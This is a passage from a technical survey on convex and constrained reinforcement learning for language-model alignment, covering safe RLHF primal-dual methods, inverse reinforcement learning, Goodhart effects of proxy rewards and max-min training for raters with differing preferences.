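The KL penalty makes the payoff in RLHF curved in the policy, but the payoff is still linear in the multiplier $\lambda$. Li and colleagues' toy problem has one prompt and two answers, with helpfulness rewards of 1 and 0, and the constraint allows the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives the first answer 30% of the time, so it is the optimum, and the correct multiplier is 1. But with $\beta=0.05$, the best policy is very sensitive to errors in the multiplier, giving the first answer 76% of the time if $\lambda=0.9$ and only 5% of the time if $\lambda=1.1$. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates never converged.

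The optimistic primal-dual method of Li and colleagues stops the cycling by using two updates per round. Both players first make a trial update, and each then makes its real update in response to the other's trial value instead of its old one. If developers could optimise answer probabilities exactly, the distance of the last policy and multiplier from the optimum would be at most a constant times $\rho^t$ after $t$ rounds, for some $\rho<1$. For neural networks, the last policy only comes within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in each update and on $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability that the policies may give to any answer. Needing such a minimum is demanding for a language model, because the probability of a particular long answer can be extremely small.

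Optimistic updates aren't always necessary. According to a linear approximation near the optimum, ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge in the toy problem if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps the oscillation. A larger $\beta$ would allow larger steps.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using about 27,000 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic version works with large step sizes, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method. The scores also came from the same kind of learned reward and cost models used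 in training, so they don't show whether people would find the answers safer.

### Fixed datasets with two sources of preferences

Another way to avoid oscillation is to solve for the best policy exactly at every multiplier. Latham and Moharrami do this for a fixed dataset in which two sources judge each pair of answers, such as a target population and a protected group. The goal is to maximise the population's reward, minus the KL penalty, while guaranteeing the protected group a minimum average reward. For each $\lambda$, the closed-form policy is proportional to

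$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((R_1(x,y)+\lambda R_2(x,y))/\beta\big),$$

so the whole problem reduces to finding one number. The search is easy because the protected group's average reward never falls as $\lambda$ rises. Its slope is the average variance of $R_2$ across answers, divided by $\beta$. The algorithm starts at $\lambda=0$ and takes small steps towards the point where the constraint is just satisfied.

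After $T$ steps, the last policy falls short of the minimum by at most

$$\varepsilon_2+\frac{L\Lambda}{T+1},$$

where $\varepsilon_2$ bounds the error in the estimate of $R_2$, $\Lambda$ is the largest multiplier the algorithm allows, and $L$ bounds the slope. More computation shrinks the second term, but only more or better data can reduce the first. A cautious variant raises the required minimum by $\varepsilon_2$ and finds the multiplier by bisection. With high probability, the policy it returns meets the original requirement. If the data are too weak to certify that the stricter requirement can be met, the algorithm stops without returning a policy.

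These guarantees assume that each reward is linear in known features and that the algorithm can compute exact averages over all answers. Computing those averages may be feasible when the model chooses from a short list, but it is much less feasible when the model can write anything.

Latham and Moharrami's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF uses such a list, with only two candidate answers per prompt. It maximises safety while requiring a helpfulness score at least 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest possible score. On the 74,000 training examples, helpfulness rose from $-0.887$ to $-0.648$, just short of the required $-0.647$, and safety rose from $-1.900$ to $-1.603$. On 7,000 test examples, the policy met the requirement. The scores are again estimates from the fitted reward models, and the labels describe two qualities of an answer, not the preferences of two groups.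 The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem about the last policy, because it used an averaged multiplier and a heuristic step size.

### Constraints without a reward model

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation this requires, and instead combines the Lagrangian game with DPO.

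Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also avoid fitting reward and cost models. They model conversations that may continue indefinitely as a discounted constrained MDP. Their methods require a known link function, which converts the difference in reward between two conversations into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The methods invert this function to convert observed preferences back into reward differences.

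One of their algorithms uses these differences to estimate how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The other estimates the gradient by comparing conversations from slightly different policies. To update the multiplier, both also use raters' judgments of whether a single conversation is harmful. Each judgment is equivalent to comparing the conversation with an imaginary one exactly on the limit, so it supplies the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack.

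Liu, Kline and Wei prove that both algorithms converge to the global optimum, using a number of updates and human queries polynomial in the inverse of the error. The result applies to policies with separate parameters for every state and action, which no language model has. The approach also needs new human judgements throughout training, while a reward model can score any number of new answers once fitted.

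### When the utility itself may be wrong

A reward model fitted to comparisons is only an estimate. In their work on robust general utility, Liu and colleagues protect against such errors by considering a whole set $\Xi$ of possible utilities and optimising for the worst one:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ F_\xi(d).$$

If every $F_\xi$ is concave, the problem is still a convex MDP. For example, suppose the designer of the fork knows that one side gives a reward of 1 per step, but not which side. The worst-case utility is then the smaller of the two occupancies, and the best policy is $p=1/2$. Constrained RL also fits this form, with the multiplier as $\xi$.

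Liu and colleagues propose two algorithms:

- If the cost $-F_\xi$ is strongly concave in $\xi$, the algorithm takes several steps towards the worst $\xi$, then one step to improve the policy. After $K$ rounds, the average squared gradient is of order $1/\sqrt K$, apart from estimation errors.
- Without this concavity, the worst $\xi$ may jump as the policy changes. This can happen if the features that define an exploration goal differ between training and deployment. The algorithm then adds penalties that keep the policy and $\xi$ close to their previous values, and looks one step ahead before each update. The squared gradient falls like $(\log K)/K$, provided that the gradients everywhere are consistent with moving towards at least one common solution.

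The algorithm for the strongly concave case was tested on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The utility was the helpfulness reward minus $\xi$ times the harm cost, with $\xi$ between zero and a fixed maximum. The corresponding cost fell during training and then levelled off.

This experiment is weak evidence for the framework. The stated utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is no more general than ordinary constrained RLHF. The utility is also linear in $\xi$, although the convergence theorem requires strong concavity. The PPO settings include a KL coefficient, which suggests that training used a nonlinear penalty missing from the stated objective. Liu and colleagues report only the combined objective, so readers can't tell whether the model met the safety limit. Here $\xi$ is the constraint's multiplier, so the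 experiment doesn't test whether the policy holds up when the helpfulness or harm scores are wrong.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so training doesn't need human comparisons. The probability $p(x)$ that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly is linear in the occupancy measure. Ordinary RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximises the average of $p(x)$ over prompts.

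Two common alternatives are concave in $p$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^k$. The other alternative is the log success probability, $\log p$, which Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, regard as the more principled objective. The recovered reward for a correct answer is the slope of the objective:

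| Objective | Reward for a correct answer | If $p=0.01$ | If $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8, $1-(1-p)^8$ | $8(1-p)^7$ | 7.46 | 0.06 |
| Log success, $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 |

Both concave objectives therefore give more weight to hard prompts. The average of $\log p(x)$ over equally likely prompts is Nash welfare with prompts in place of people. Unlike in the fairness problems, answering one prompt correctly doesn't prevent the model from answering another. If the model could choose its answer probabilities separately for each prompt, all three objectives would have the same optimum, $p=1$ everywhere. The objectives differ in practice because one network with limited capacity and training time has to handle every prompt.

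Tajwar and colleagues relate the objectives through the identity

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term of the sum. MaxRL samples $N$ answers to each prompt and averages the policy gradient contributions of the correct ones, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of by $N$. On average, this gives the first $N$ terms, and a correct answer has a weight of $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. With $p=0.01$ and 16 samples, the weight is 14.9, compared with the 100 that $\log p$ would give. Taking more samples only reduces noise in ordinary RL, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to $\log p$.

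Tajwar and colleagues first tested this on image classification, where they could also maximise the log probability directly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched direct maximisation, while a standard policy gradient method made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with 1,024 samples per image. On reasoning tasks, they compared MaxRL with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm for language models. They report that MaxRL used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently when a perfect checker selected the correct answers. That advantage depends on the checker, since extra attempts are much less useful if nobody can tell which one is right.

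## Can the objective itself be learned from demonstrations or comparisons?

If the utility of a convex MDP is known, "recovering a reward" means computing the utility's gradient. The phrase can also mean inferring an unknown objective from what people do or prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) does this with demonstrations, by looking for rewards that would make an expert's behaviour optimal.

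### The set of rewards that explain a behaviour

A fixed reward $r$ explains an expert with occupancy measure $d_E$ if

$$r\cdot d_E\ \ge\ r\cdot d\qquad\text{for every } d\in\mathcal K.$$

The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form the feasible reward set. In the fork, let $b_L$ and $b_R$ again be the rewards for the first move, and $r_L$ and $r_R$ the rewards per step on each side. If the expert always goes left, the feasible rewards are those with

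$$0.1(b_L-b_R)+0.9(r_L-r_R)\ \ge\ 0.$$

If the expert goes left with probability 2/3, the left-hand side must be exactly zero.

The feasible set never contains just one reward. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, and doubling a feasible reward gives another one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general theorem that describes the whole set. In an MDP without constraints, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

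$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-c(s,a),$$

where $v$ is any function of the state, $c$ is never negative, and $c(s,a)=0$ wherever the expert's occupancy is positive. The terms with $v$, known as potential shaping, don't affect the ranking of policies. The term $c$ penalises actions that the expert never takes, and the expert's behaviour puts no upper limit on these penalties.

The same set has a description as a linear programme, in which $r$ and $v$ are both unknown:

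$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,\qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)=r\cdot d_E.$$

The inequalities ensure that $v(s)$ is at least the best total reward obtainable from $s$, so the left-hand side of the equation is an upper bound on every policy's return. If the expert's return equals this bound, the expert is optimal.

A researcher who needs a single reward must use some further criterion to choose it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses one that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000. It favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one in each state, and penalises the sum of the rewards' absolute values. In a 16-by-16 grid, with the expert's full policy as input, the inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the two had the same optimal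 action in 94% of states. If the penalty is too large, the method returns a reward of zero.

It is also likely to return zero if the expert pursues several conflicting goals in turn. Zhu and colleagues therefore split such demonstrations into segments and infer a separate reward for each. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) describes a similar convex programme that allows the expert's actions to be slightly suboptimal but penalises the deviation.

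### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

In practice, the learner has only a sample of the expert's runs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, estimate both the occupancy and the transitions from this sample. The expert's occupancy may violate the conservation law under the estimated transitions, so they replace that equation with inequalities that allow some tolerance. They also allow the expert to be slightly suboptimal. The feasible set remains a polytope, and state-action pairs that never appear in the data get a reward of zero.

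With $N$ runs and sufficient coverage, the expert is within about $\sqrt{SA/N}$ of optimal under every reward in the estimated set, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. This guarantee is limited because a reward of zero satisfies it perfectly. Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest choosing the reward that maximises the gap in return between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random.

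Comparisons fit into the same linear programme. If a rater prefers one run to another, the reward should give that run a higher return. Since a run's return is linear in the reward, each comparison adds one linear constraint. This requires no model of how raters choose, such as Bradley-Terry, although contradictory comparisons can be satisfied only with slack. The 2024 work proves that the fitted reward generalises to comparisons outside the data. It also gives an example where the linear programme identifies the optimal policy but maximum likelihood does not.

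### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Suppose that in the fork, the left is truly worth 1 per step and the right 0, but a demonstrator goes left only 80% of the time. Ordinary inverse RL then excludes the true reward, because only a reward that makes both sides equally good explains a randomised choice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead give each demonstrator $k$ a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far their return may fall below the optimum. The equation in the linear programme becomes

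$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)-r\cdot d_k\ \le\ \epsilon_k,$$

and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator.

The demonstrator in the fork falls short of the optimum by $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. If $\epsilon=0.18$ and both rewards are between 0 and 1, $r_L-r_R$ can lie anywhere from $-0.25$ to 1. Adding a second demonstrator who goes left 95% of the time, with $\epsilon=0.045$, raises the lower end to about $-0.05$. This rules out most of the rewards that favour the right and keeps the true reward in the set.

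Kim and colleagues (2026) prove two bounds on how suboptimal the truly best policy can look under any remaining reward. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best occupancy and their declared limits are small. The second doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to the best occupancy, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's constraint. The declared limits must then be nearly exact, because a loose limit excludes few rewards and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

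The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of them useful shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, so adding demonstrators covered more portals without making individual demonstrators better. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse RL, assumes that demonstrators are exponentially more likely to choose better behaviour. The table shows the suboptimality of the best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps (lower is better).

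| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy inverse RL tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The feasible-set method can learn about each portal from the one demonstrator who knows it.

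A neural-network version used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The trained model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. The experiment measured only this ranking and did not train a policy on the learned scores. The method needs the limits $\epsilon_k$, which are often unknown. Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

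### When the person's goal is a concave utility

Suppose an expert at the fork goes left half the time to cover both sides evenly. Any fixed reward that makes this behavior optimal also makes every other policy optimal, so an agent trained on it may always go left.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, by Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, gives an example in which the true reward is not even in the feasible set. A ship's captain values port A at 10, port B at 5 and port C at 1, and the shortest route to A passes dangerous water worth $-100$. The captain is tired and prone to mistakes, so they take a wandering but safer route to B. One can model this as maximising

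$$F(d)=r\cdot d-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\Vert\,d_0),$$

where $d_0$ is the occupancy of a habitual, low-effort policy and $\lambda$ is the cost of departing from it. Under the reward $r$ alone, only the direct route to A is optimal. Standard inverse RL therefore excludes the captain's true reward, however many voyages it observes.

The problem is easier if the curved part of the utility is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study utilities of the form $r\cdot d-f(d)$, where $f$ is a known convex function and $r$ is unknown. If $f$ is differentiable at $d_E$, the expert is optimal exactly when $r-\nabla f(d_E)$ is in the ordinary feasible set.

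If $f$ is $-\beta$ times the entropy of the agent's choices, the expert takes every action sometimes, so the penalty $c$ disappears and the demonstrations identify $r$ up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, where $r$ can also differ on sets that the expert visits with probability zero. In the fork, an expert who goes left with probability $p$ reveals that

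$$0.1(b_L-b_R)+0.9(r_L-r_R)=0.1\,\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=2/3$ and $\beta=1$, with no reward for the first move, the left is worth 0.077 more per step than the right. If we instead assume $\beta=10$, the same behaviour implies a preference ten times as strong, 0.77 per step.

Other choices of $f$ identify the reward less precisely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, where the second action is worth 2 more than the first. With $f(d)=\tfrac12\lVert d\rVert^2$, the expert always takes the second action, but this behaviour shows only that it is worth at least 1 more. Constraints have a similar effect. Suppose entropy regularisation replaces the squared norm and the expert may take the second action at most 75% of the time. The expert then takes it exactly 75% of the time, which shows only that the difference is at least $\log 3\approx1.10$.

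For a strictly convex $f$, there is also a bound on how much data the learner needs. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is a weighted sum of 10 features between $-1$ and 1, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. Then about 19,000 runs of 42 steps each are enough to find, with 95% probability, a policy whose utility is within 0.1 of the expert's. The bound does not depend on the number of states.

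A reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in one environment may fail in another. In the fork, a reward of 1 per step on the left ranks all policies the same way as a reward of 9 for the first move to the left. If the two moves swap destinations, the per-step reward leads the agent to the left side, while the reward for the move leads it to the right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions on $f$, for a reward to transfer to all slightly different transition probabilities and all constraint limits, it must be known up to a constant. Restricting the reward to a few suitable features can make it possible to learn the reward this precisely.

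If the curved part is unknown, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* replaces the fixed reward with a function $R(s,a,d)$ that can depend on occupancy. It uses the equivalence with mean-field games, in which $d$ describes a crowd. A function $R$ is feasible if no individual gains by departing from the crowd's behaviour:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ d\cdot R(\cdot,\cdot,d_E)\;=\;d_E\cdot R(\cdot,\cdot,d_E).$$

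This set contains the gradient of the true utility. But the condition involves $R$ only at the observed occupancy $d_E$, so it does not constrain how the reward changes when behaviour changes. In the fork at $p=1/2$, the entropy of visits, $-(p-\tfrac12)^2$ and indifference all satisfy the condition. Observing the same person in other environments would help. Suppose the fork is changed so that choosing right leads to the left half the time. Someone who wants an even split will then always choose right, whereas an indifferent person has no reason to.

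The work shows that, under additional convexity assumptions, an existing algorithm finds an approximately feasible $R$ in about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. It assumes known transitions, gives no guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations, and contains no experiments.

### Comparing runs and comparing distributions

Comparisons between single runs have a similar limitation. In the fork, a rater's choices between a run to the left and a run to the right can show which run they prefer, but not whether they would like half of all runs to go each way. If the choices split evenly, a Bradley-Terry model gives both runs the same score. The average score is then the same for every $p$, even if the rater thinks an even split is much better than either extreme.

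To learn such a preference, one has to ask about distributions, for example by showing two batches of runs or describing two policies' long-run effects. Fitting a concave utility to the answers is still a linear programme. For each occupancy $d_i$ in the questions, the unknowns are the utility $F_i$ and a supergradient $g_i$. A preference for $d_i$ over $d_j$ requires $F_i\ge F_j$, usually by some margin, and concavity requires

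$$F_j\ \le\ F_i+g_i\cdot(d_j-d_i)\qquad\text{for all } i,j.$$

If the rater prefers the even split to both "always left" and "always right", no linear utility fits those preferences, but many concave ones do. Each $g_i$ has an entry for every state-action pair, so in a large environment the rater's answers would leave most of the utility undetermined. This is less of a problem if the utility depends on only a few returns. People may also find it harder to judge distributions than single runs.

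Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, use occupancy measures and comparisons to choose which options to show a user, rather than to infer a reward. At each step, the learner shows the user two options, such as two recommendations, and observes which one the user prefers. The pair shown can affect the next state. Preferences may be cyclic and may change arbitrarily between runs, so there may be no stable reward behind them. The learner instead tries to show options with high Borda scores, where an option's Borda score is the probability that it beats a randomly chosen opponent.

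A policy's total loss is linear in its occupancy over states and pairs. After each run, the algorithm chooses a new point in the occupancy polytope that balances low estimated losses against high entropy. It also compares a uniformly random pair with a fixed probability in every state it visits, because one such comparison gives unbiased estimates for all options there. With $m$ options, $H$ steps per run and $T$ runs, the total regret is of order

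$$(H^3Sm)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

apart from logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Halving the average regret therefore takes about eight times as many runs. If the choice of pair didn't affect the next state, the regret would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, because informative comparisons could not lead the learner into bad states. The preferences still concern single options, so this approach doesn't reveal a preference for one distribution of behaviour over another either.

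### What a slightly wrong reward does

Inferred rewards are rarely exact. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this effect using the occupancy polytope in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They take the proxy, which is the reward used in training, and the true reward, remove from each any part that gives every policy the same return, and measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

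Suppose an MDP has one state and three actions, with true rewards of 9, 10 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 9 and 0. The polytope is a triangle, and the angle between the two reward vectors, projected onto its plane, is about 10 degrees. Training starts at the centre of the triangle, where the agent chooses each action equally often. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves in a straight line until the probability of the third action reaches zero, then follows the edge to the corner where the agent always takes the first action.

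| Point in training | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Reaching the edge | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 9.53 | 9.47 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 9 |

The true return rises at first because avoiding the third action improves both the proxy and the true return. Once the policy no longer takes that action, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing the second action with the first, which lowers the true return.

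Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement in occupancy falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector, measured after removing the part that doesn't affect the ranking. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality reversed.) In the example, the threshold is 1.41. The gain is 7.79 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so training stops at the edge. But if the true rewards were 10, 8 and 0, which are also within 10 degrees of the proxy, stopping there would give a return of 9.05 instead of 10.

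Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grids, trees and random MDPs, using proxies that mixed the true reward with another random reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Because the proxies were random, this figure is not an estimate of how often rewards learned from people cause the problem. Early stopping prevented every such fall in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The stopping rule also requires an upper bound on the angle, and its guarantee fails if the true angle is larger. They also cite a 2023 study by Gao and others, which found the same rise and fall in language models trained against a reward model. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more data.

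The designer can maximise the lowest return over all rewards of a given size within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, instead of stopping early. This problem is again a convex MDP. In the three-action example, if every candidate reward averages zero over the actions, the best policy is the same mixture that early stopping produces.

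## How can one policy serve people whose preferences differ?

RLHF usually pools many raters' comparisons and fits one reward model to them. When raters disagree, the fitting procedure determines how much each person's preferences count, perhaps without anyone having chosen that weighting.

Suppose that three quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, while the other quarter prefer B 99% of the time. If everyone labels equally often, A wins 52.75% of the pooled comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives A the higher reward. If we instead fit a reward to each group and average the rewards by group size, B's reward is higher by 0.51. The results differ because averaging rewards gives more weight to consistent preferences than pooling does. Pooling also gives raters who label twice as many pairs twice the weight.

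Pooling can also obscure a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If we model the two groups separately, B maximizes both Nash welfare and the minimum return among deterministic policies. A 50/50 lottery between A and C has the same expected returns as B, but every draw gives one group a reward of 0.

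### Can one reward represent several groups?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They assume that each group follows a Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are linear in known features of length at most $D$, and that data are unlimited. The pooled model then reproduces the population's average preference probabilities. If a group makes up a share $\eta$ of the population, the parameters of the pooled reward differ from that group's own by at least

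$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{4D}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and the result requires $\epsilon > 0$. The bound is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

A wrong reward matters because it leads to a worse policy for the group. With a KL penalty, the closed form for RLHF gives the loss exactly. If $\pi_u$ is the best policy for group $u$, a policy $\pi$ costs that group

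$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

For example, suppose 80% of people prefer A three times out of four, and the other 20% prefer B three times out of four. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta=0.5$. The majority's best policy gives A with probability 0.9, and the minority's gives it with probability 0.1. The best policy for the pooled reward gives A with probability 0.78. Compared with each group's best policy, this lowers the majority's objective by 0.03 and the minority's by 0.64. A policy that gives A half the time lowers each group's objective by 0.26.

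No shared policy reduces both losses to zero, so every compromise fails the theorem's standard. The theorem also doesn't rule out training a good compromise with a single reward. In the example, a reward of zero for both answers makes an even split the unique optimum, because the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference. More generally, the best max-min policy is the unique optimum for some weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the same KL penalty. The theorem is therefore an argument against pooling comparisons. Developers still need to know the groups' separate rewards to find the right weights.

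### Max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to maximise the return of the worst-off group, minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E[R_u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so this is a convex MDP. Where one group is strictly worst off, the recovered reward is that group's reward minus the usual KL term. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the method first sorts the raters:

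1. It starts with a chosen number of reward models.
2. It assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's comparisons most likely.
3. It refits each model to its own raters, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
4. It then trains the policy with PPO, each time using the reward of the group that currently has the lowest return.

An early experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of the raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min model wrote positive and short ones. These preferences hardly conflict, since one review can satisfy both groups.

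A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the majority was ten times the size of the minority. The table gives win rates (%) against the original model for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 also judged the answers, according to each group's preferences.

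| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With a 10:1 ratio, the minority did worse than under the original model in all three pairs. The reward models for max-min training came from a balanced set of 60 simulated users, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward for equal groups. Max-min training's advantage over that reward is mostly 1 to 3 points, but the test had only 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 7 points for each win rate. The experiment is better evidence that unbalanced pooling does harm than that max-min training helps.

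### Mixing policies without further reinforcement learning

Max-min training needs several reward models and an unstable, expensive round of RL. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this round by combining policies that developers have already trained for separate preferences, for instance with DPO. They use the minimax theorem to exchange the order of the max-min problem. For a given set of weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one, the best policy is

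$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x,\lambda)}\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where $Z(x,\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The max-min weights are those that minimise the average of $\log Z(x,\lambda)$ over prompts. This is a convex problem with only one unknown per preference. The algorithm samples answers from the reference policy, estimates the slope and adjusts the weights by online mirror descent.

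Before combining the rewards, Wang and colleagues normalise each one by subtracting a constant for each prompt, which turns it into $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This can change the result a great deal. In the two-answer example, suppose each group's rewards initially average zero, so the max-min policy gives A half the time. Adding 2 to both of the majority's rewards changes none of its comparisons, but the minority now has the lower return under every policy. Unnormalised max-min therefore switches to the minority's favourite policy, which gives A only 10% of the time. Normalisation removes the added constant, so the policy again gives A half the time. With normalised rewards, MPO minimises the largest loss that any group suffers relative to its own best policy.

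The normalisation doesn't remove differences of scale. If the minority preferred B 90% of the time instead of 75%, MPO would lower the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.35. The higher rate might mean that the minority feels more strongly, or only that it labelled more carefully.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the preferences. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates (in percent) against the reference model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reward Soups mixes the three trained models with equal weights.

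| Method | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MPO had the best minimum in both settings, although with the weaker penalty it was less helpful than the reference model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because MaxMin-RLHF used existing reward models, while MPO used policies trained directly on preference data. MPO also requires keeping several models in memory. Its formula normalises over complete answers, which is impractical for long text. Mixing the models' next-token probabilities avoids this but generally gives a different distribution.

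### Learning several rewards from limited data

Zhong and colleagues study how many comparisons a developer needs when each party has its own reward. Their dataset is fixed, and each comparison is labeled with the party that made it. Each party's reward is linear in $d$ known features, but its parameters lie in an unknown space of only $r$ dimensions that all parties share. Parties can weigh accuracy and politeness differently, for example, and each party's comparisons still help to identify the shared dimensions for the others.

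The method fits all the rewards together and builds a confidence set around each one. It then scores a policy by its welfare under the worst rewards in those sets, and chooses the policy with the best score. With $M$ parties, $n$ comparisons from each, and probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in welfare is at most of order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\Big)}.$$

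The coefficient $C^*$ is small if the data cover the features of the answers that the best policy would give. Learning each reward separately would replace the bracket with roughly $d$. With 1,000 features, 3 shared dimensions and 100 parties, the bracket is about 100 instead of 1,000 if we ignore logarithms and constants. Including the logarithm of $d$ alone would cancel most of this reduction, so the advantage is clear only with many more parties or features.

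The bound has the same form for the utilitarian average, Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) and max-min. The rewards are learned in the same way in all three cases, and the welfare function is applied only afterwards. If every party's return is within $\Delta$ of its estimate, the average and the minimum are also within $\Delta$ of their estimates. The geometric mean differs from its estimate by at most $\Delta$ times the ratio of the highest possible return to the lowest.

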